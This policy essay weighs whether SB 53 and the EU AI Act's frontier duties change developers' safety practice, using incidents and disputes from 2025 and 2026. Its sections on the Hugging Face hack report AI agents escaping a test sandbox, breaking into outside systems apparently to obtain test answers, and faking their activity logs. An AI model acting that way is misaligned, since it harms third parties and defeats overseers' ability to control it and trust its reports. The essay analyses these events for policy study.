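Relaxing a safety law does the public little harm if developers would do the same work without it. In November 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said the companies it covers "are basically already doing these things", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025). The opposing view is that companies drop voluntary safeguards under competitive or political pressure. Events since the duties began give some support to both views. Companies have published more, and regulators have asked hard questions, but by early December 2026 no authority had announced a fine under SB 53 or the AI Act's frontier duties.

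### Voluntary practice before the laws

Twelve companies, not including Mistral, had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Twenty had promised to, sixteen of them at the Seoul summit in May 2024, so at least eight had not kept their promise.

California gives much the same reason for having a law. The state's emergency office, Cal OES, acknowledges in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but says not all of them report in a way that is "consistent and sufficient".

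Ji's observation also weakens the case for regulation less than it seems to. CSIS points out that the state bills that became law are the modest ones that "mirror industrial practice", while stricter ones failed. Legislators had dropped compulsory audits and the ban on dangerous releases, two requirements that companies had not already accepted. The remaining duties were therefore likely to resemble existing practice, which doesn't show that the dropped ones would have been redundant.

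### Pledges to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy included a promise to pause development if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 dropped that promise. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as keeping what had worked and adding transparency and accountability. Anthropic's main justification, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, was that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, so a company that stops alone falls behind without making the world much safer. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement relayed by Firstpost, the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

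Anthropic's old pledge was not quite as firm as it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account from inside the company, notes that it had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, and that some of the companies made their pledges depend on what competitors do.

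Anthropic's explanation is close to Alex Bores's argument for a minimum legal standard that binds every company. But that standard would have to include a duty to stop, and SB 53 has none. Anthropic made the change less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect.

Companies have also separated their voluntary promises from their legal ones. TensorFeed, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025, and that OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026. With this split, a company can promise more in the voluntary document without risking a fine for falling short. However, California can then enforce only the compliance document, which the company's lawyers have reason to keep modest.

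Companies sometimes hold back a model without being ordered to. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because it did badly in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. This is good evidence that internal testing can stop a release, but weaker evidence that laws are unnecessary, because the Commission could by then take a model off the European market and California's attorney general was already investigating the company.

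### The first alleged breach of SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman had said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework called for safeguards meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had apparently released the model without them.

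OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and expert judgement. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

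The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release, which seems right whichever reading is correct. A framework does little to constrain a company that can settle an ambiguity in its own favour on release day, and a regulator would have to prove that the company's reading was unreasonable.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. ARI, an advocacy group, had predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The Midas Project found the problem in this case by comparing two public documents, but outsiders can't use that method to find tests that a company never ran or ran badly.

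### The Hugging Face hack and California's threshold

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack with their safety filters switched off. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated test environment connected to the outside only through a service for fetching software. They found an unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 AI agents took part and that agents faked parts of their activity logs.

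Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that OpenAI did not have to report the hack to the state because it "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been injured, and KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

The exclusion may be narrower than that. It covers deception in a test designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking. If the faked logs misled OpenAI's staff and showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, the company might have had to report them. The outside investigators published their findings on the logs in late August, after Snow had spoken. But the office gave no sign of changing its position, and told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

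The public learned about this hack because the victim noticed it and OpenAI then published an account. But Mission Local cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report that incident either.

Even when a company reports an incident, outsiders may not find out. CalMatters (2025) explained that the public can't obtain incident reports through records requests, and that the emergency office will publish its first report on incidents in 2027. Until then, only the state government and the companies can know whether companies have filed many reports or none. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

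California's strongest response came from its attorney general, Rob Bonta, who served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (Law360, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*) and sued the company on 16 November. He blames the Hugging Face hack on a lack of safeguards (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). He also called it "entirely foreseeable" and accused OpenAI of misleading the public about safety (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The state wants a court to order changes at the company (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

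The lawsuit is not a clear success for SB 53. The law's penalty is a fine, while the state is seeking court-ordered changes, and California could challenge misleading business claims long before it had a frontier AI law. Even OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

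*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends the law as a way to produce evidence for later rules. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose their reasoning, and the government checks their claims. The paper still urges California to improve its capacity to evaluate models and to ensure companies report enough about serious incidents. Events in the summer of 2026 support the second recommendation, because the state learned about the most informative incident so far from the company's public statement.

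### Outside checks on the developer's terms

OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the hack. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. They could therefore explain what the agents did, but could not assess whether OpenAI should have stopped the agents sooner.

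A voluntary review can still be critical. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. METR called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

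Anthropic deserves credit for allowing a review that turned out this way. The review shows why publication is a poor substitute for access, since someone who read only the public report would probably have overrated the monitoring. A developer that expects a bad result can decline a voluntary review or narrow its scope. The same problem could affect the auditors that six companies have agreed to hire under the White House Accord.

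### The Commission's first four months

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the frontier duties on 2 August 2026, just after the hacks became public. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and into Anthropic, whose Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

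The Commission has sent both companies requests for information. According to Uuk, it asked in November how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Since the Commission had to ask how many incidents there were, it probably hadn't received full reports of them under the AI Act or the Code of Practice.

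On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

A fine is far from certain, because the AI Act exempts research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, which happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption would probably protect an unreleased model better than one already in use. OpenAI said the attack involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which implies that customers already had Sol.

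If the companies win this argument, the EU's duties will have a large gap, because developers test their most dangerous models before release. But the Commission has already got further than California's emergency office. It could demand answers without waiting for an incident to meet a reporting threshold, though someone had to make the incident public first.

### Comparing companies that signed the Code

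*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 measures of how much they disclose. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than those that didn't, mostly because they said more about matters such as usage policies. The average for all companies fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41, but the researchers had changed the measures and added new companies, which may explain part of the drop.

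The table shows the change in each company's transparency score alongside its overall grade from the Future of Life Institute, whose panel of seven experts judged a broader range of safety practices. The highest possible grade is 4.3.

| Developer | EU Code | Change in transparency score, 2024 to 2025 | Safety grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | −5 | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Signed | −14 | C (2.28) |
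| Google | Signed | −6 | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Refused | −29 | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | Not scored in 2024 | F (0.65) |
| Mistral | Signed | −37 | F (0.33) |

Signatories hold the top three places and last place. Mistral's transparency score fell by more than two thirds in the year it signed. Meta, which refused to sign, has a better safety grade than Mistral or xAI.

Companies also choose whether to sign the Code, so at best the scores show what kind of company signs. If open companies always scored 50, secretive ones always scored 30, and only the open ones signed, signatories would lead by 20 points even though the Code had changed nothing. With 13 companies, one outlier such as IBM, which scored 95, can create or hide a slight difference between groups. Wan and colleagues also finalised their scores before October 2025, within two months of the start of the EU's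 duties and before SB 53 took effect.

Comparing the same companies over time is more useful. California's SB 53 came into force between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept their grades, OpenAI and xAI fell, and Meta rose from D to D+. These results do not suggest a large effect, though the grades also reflect matters outside these laws, such as military use, and the institute campaigns for stricter regulation.

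The institute found that all five companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, which is the clearest sign that the duties had an effect. It also found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority, so the duties may have mainly changed what companies write down.

### When a mandate raises safety investment

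*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives a theory of when a legal minimum matters. In the theory, one company provides an AI model, and several competing firms build products on it. Accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, cost the firms money. The company and the firms can both prevent accidents by training the model on more safety data.

If the provider uses n units of data and a firm adds k units of its own, the firm's product has a safety level of k + n^ρ. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data suits each firm's task less well than the firm's own data. Above a safety level Tsoy calls k_m, more safety isn't worth the price to the firm. The firm therefore adds only enough data to reach that level, or k = max(0, k_m − n^ρ).

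For example, suppose ρ is ½ and each firm wants a safety level of 10. With s = √n and costs chosen to keep the numbers simple, Tsoy's formula gives the provider a profit of 2[16 − 100/max(s, 10) + min(s, 10)] − (n − 1)/4. Without a law, this profit is highest at n = 16.

| Legal minimum for the provider | Provider's data (n) | Each firm adds (k) | Final safety level | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
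| None | 16 | 6 | 10 | 16.3 |
| 9 | 16 | 6 | 10 | 16.3 |
| 36 | 36 | 4 | 10 | 15.3 |
| 121 | 121 | 0 | 11 | 3.8 |
| 144 | Provider leaves | – | – | −0.4 if it stayed |

A minimum effort of 9 has no effect because the provider already does more, which is Ji's point about SB 53. A minimum of 36 more than doubles the provider's effort, but the firms cut back their own, and the final product is no safer. That minimum can still be worthwhile because the provider's work serves every firm. The product becomes safer only under a much stricter minimum, and raising it slightly further drives the provider out.

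*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* found that a weak standard that applies only to downstream firms can reduce safety, but in Tsoy's model such a standard has no effect. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simpler treatment of costs and competition.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk and assumes perfect enforcement, both of which matter a great deal here. Customers will pay for a chatbot that doesn't embarrass them, but they have little reason to pay for a lower chance of a pandemic that would mostly harm other people. The market probably provides too little of that kind of safety, so even a moderate mandate could raise it. The estimated cost of the existing duties is far too small to make a company with billions in revenue exit, though a long compulsory pause might.

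### Which duties add something

Legal duties seem to add most to voluntary practice when they cover incident reporting and outside checks. Companies choose which incidents to disclose and how much an evaluator may see, and both choices kept important facts about the 2026 hacks from the public. But a reporting duty has to cover the right events, and California's added nothing in the Hugging Face case. The state's rule on outside checks only requires companies to disclose what they chose to do.

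Penalties also matter, more because of the power to investigate that comes with them than because of the fines, which no one has paid yet. Voluntary policies don't give outsiders the right to demand answers from developers.

The duties to test models and to publish a framework probably change little at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which mostly do these things already. They could change more at companies that do less, so their effect depends on which companies the law covers. For example, the Future of Life Institute found "gaping holes" in xAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, with no data on automated AI research.

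Conditions on release may be the most valuable part of the law, because four leading companies have weakened their own promises to stop. The law could fill this gap but so far mostly hasn't. California and New York set no limit of their own on how dangerous a released model may be, and the Commission hasn't yet used its power to remove a model from the market.

A fixed starting date also seems to have some effect by itself, since companies improved their frameworks as the deadlines approached. Postponing a duty may therefore lead companies to prepare less before it begins.
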